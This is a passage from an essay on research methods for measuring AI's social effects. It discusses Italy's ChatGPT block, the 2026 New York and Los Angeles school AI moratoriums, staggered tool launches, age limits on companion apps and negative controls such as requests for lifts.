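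When ChatGPT became available again in Italy, programmers there also reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. By contrast, ChatGPT reduced the number of questions programmers asked one another on Stack Overflow. AI may give people who already work together more to discuss by helping them produce more, while removing the reason strangers had to talk. Evidence that AI displaces conversation in one setting therefore doesn't show that it does so in others.

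Many Italians tried to get around the ban. In its first working week, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than expected. If half of the users succeeded, the measured effect of the ban would be only about half the effect of losing access. Checks in *Beyond Code* suggest that these workarounds made little difference to its results.

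Italy's block on ChatGPT came too early for researchers to learn much from it about friendship. ChatGPT was four months old, and probably few Italians were used to confiding in it. A survey run every two years would also have few interviews, if any, from the four weeks of the block.

### Two school districts

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI on the same day. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) announces a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles barred generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, which surprised even some district officials. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter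 of 2022–23, but New York lifted its block within months.

Researchers could compare New York's eighth-graders with its ninth-graders and subtract the difference between those grades in earlier years, but this would not separate the effect of the AI moratorium from that of the city's new limits on screen time. The city introduced both together, and both stop after eighth grade. If eighth-graders begin to ask their classmates for help more often, the reason could be less AI or less time on laptops. Los Angeles has a similar problem, because it had restricted screen time earlier the same summer. Ninth-graders in New York are not an unrestricted group either, since high schools may use AI only in limited ways.

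The bans also cover only part of children's lives. In Los Angeles, software blocks AI on school laptops and tablets (Dale 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), but students can still use it on their phones. Suppose that giving up AI completely would change loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and that the ban removes a fifth of students' use. The expected effect is then 0.02. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, so the 3,100 in the earlier calculation become about 78,000. Even a sample that large would not be enough, because all those children live in one or two cities, and a teachers' strike or a change of curriculum in one of them would also affect the result.

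The bans are better suited to studying outcomes close to school. A survey could ask students whom they last asked for help with an assignment, and find a difference within a term. Effects on test results would take about a year to appear. If the moratoriums end on schedule, researchers who missed the start can still question students in the spring of 2027 and again after access returns.

New York also permits AI pilots for up to 50,000 high-school students. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* mentions a limited plan to evaluate the pilots and promises policy recommendations by April 2027. The district will review schools' applications individually, which probably favours schools that are keen on AI. If more schools apply than it can accept, choosing among them by lottery would cost little and would turn the pilots into a proper experiment.

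### Shorter and longer interruptions

Launches can be as useful as bans for studying cause. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it gave the tool to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis and finds that the tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes. Australians could still write petitions with ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of adding one more AI tool to those already available. It assumes that people in all four countries used outside tools to a similar extent.

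People usually choose when to start using an AI companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies quasi-experimental methods to social media posts, but someone who downloads a companion app after a breakup would probably have begun to post differently even without the app. An age limit would provide a better comparison. If an app admitted only adults, researchers could compare people who had just turned 18 with people a few months younger, and check whether any gap between them had existed before the rule. Teenagers who lie about their age would make the effect look smaller.

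| Event | What it could test | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a few hours | Whether people message friends or post on forums instead | The same day |
| National block | Whom people ask for help, and how much they talk with others | Weeks, if a survey is already running |
| School ban | Help from classmates and teachers, then test results | A term to a year |
| Price cut in one country | Advice-seeking, and contact with friends | Months |
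| Age limit on companion apps | AI companionship and loneliness | A year or more |

An outage shows what people do when a chatbot is unavailable for an afternoon, and many will wait or open another one. None of these events would show the effect of growing up with AI, because measuring that effect would require keeping AI from some children for most of their childhood.

### Outcomes that AI should not affect

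When no natural experiment is available, a *negative control* can still help. This is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect but other likely causes would. For example, a chatbot can give someone advice but can't drive them to the airport, so requests for lifts can serve as a control for requests for advice. If people ask friends for advice less often but for lifts as often as before, AI becomes a more likely explanation. If requests for lifts fall too, people may be withdrawing from their friends for some other reason, such as working from home.

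In the Facebook study, the site's arrival changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking but not about their use of other drugs. This fits what students could see on Facebook at the time. A general change in campus life might have changed both beliefs.

Suppose that requests for advice fall from 60 to 52 percent, as at the start of this section, and requests for lifts fall from 40 to 35 percent. If the general withdrawal lowers both by the same number of points, it accounts for 5 of the 8 points and leaves 3 for AI or something else specific to advice. If it instead lowers both by the same proportion, an eighth, advice should fall to 52.5 percent, which leaves only half a point. Several negative controls with different starting levels would help to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

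AI could still be the cause if people ask their friends for both less advice and fewer lifts. Friends who no longer talk about their problems may drift apart and, after a few years, stop asking each other for lifts. Lifts therefore work best as a control early on, before the fall in advice has had time to affect them. If only requests for advice fall, the cause may be something other than AI, since podcasts and online forums also offer advice but not lifts. Researchers could test that explanation by asking where people went for advice instead, and by checking whether the decline is steepest for the kinds of problem that people most often take to chatbots.
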